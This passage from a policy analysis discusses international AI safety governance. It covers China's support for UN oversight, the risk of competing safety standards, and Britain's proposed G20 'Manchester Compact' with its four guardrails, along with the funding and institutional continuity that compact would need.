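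China's support for UN oversight has not yet been seriously tested. While the United States refuses such oversight, nobody is likely to ask Chinese companies to open their models to UN inspectors, so China risks little by backing the principle. An offer to let foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model would be a better sign of China's intentions.

The new organisation could also weaken a UN role. Training officials and sharing open models would do little harm, but a second set of safety standards would let developers pick the easier set, a problem that Zelli and colleagues described in climate and energy.

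### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
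- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second and third guardrails match the needs for information and outside testing. The announcement contains no penalty for a company or country that refuses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them and other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so Britain will be asking others for commitments it has not yet put into its own law.

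Unlike UN-Oceans and UN-Energy, the Compact would start with a host that has expert staff and money. The latest British budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The G20's main weakness is that it has no permanent secretariat and its presidency changes every year. UN-Energy similarly relied on one energetic chair, and it remained a small network. Britain should therefore settle before the end of 2027 who will collect the incident reports, who will pay for the work and what happens when a report does not arrive. The Panel could include the results in its annual report, which would give the Compact an institutional base that lasts beyond one presidency.

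Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Without them, a compact among the other members could still set a common standard for incident reports, but the most important incidents would probably happen in countries that had not signed it. Trump's objection to "any form of globalist regulation" may leave room for a voluntary agreement, particularly if the British present it as safety testing between governments. Such an agreement would be easier to get than a treaty, but a future government could also abandon it more easily.
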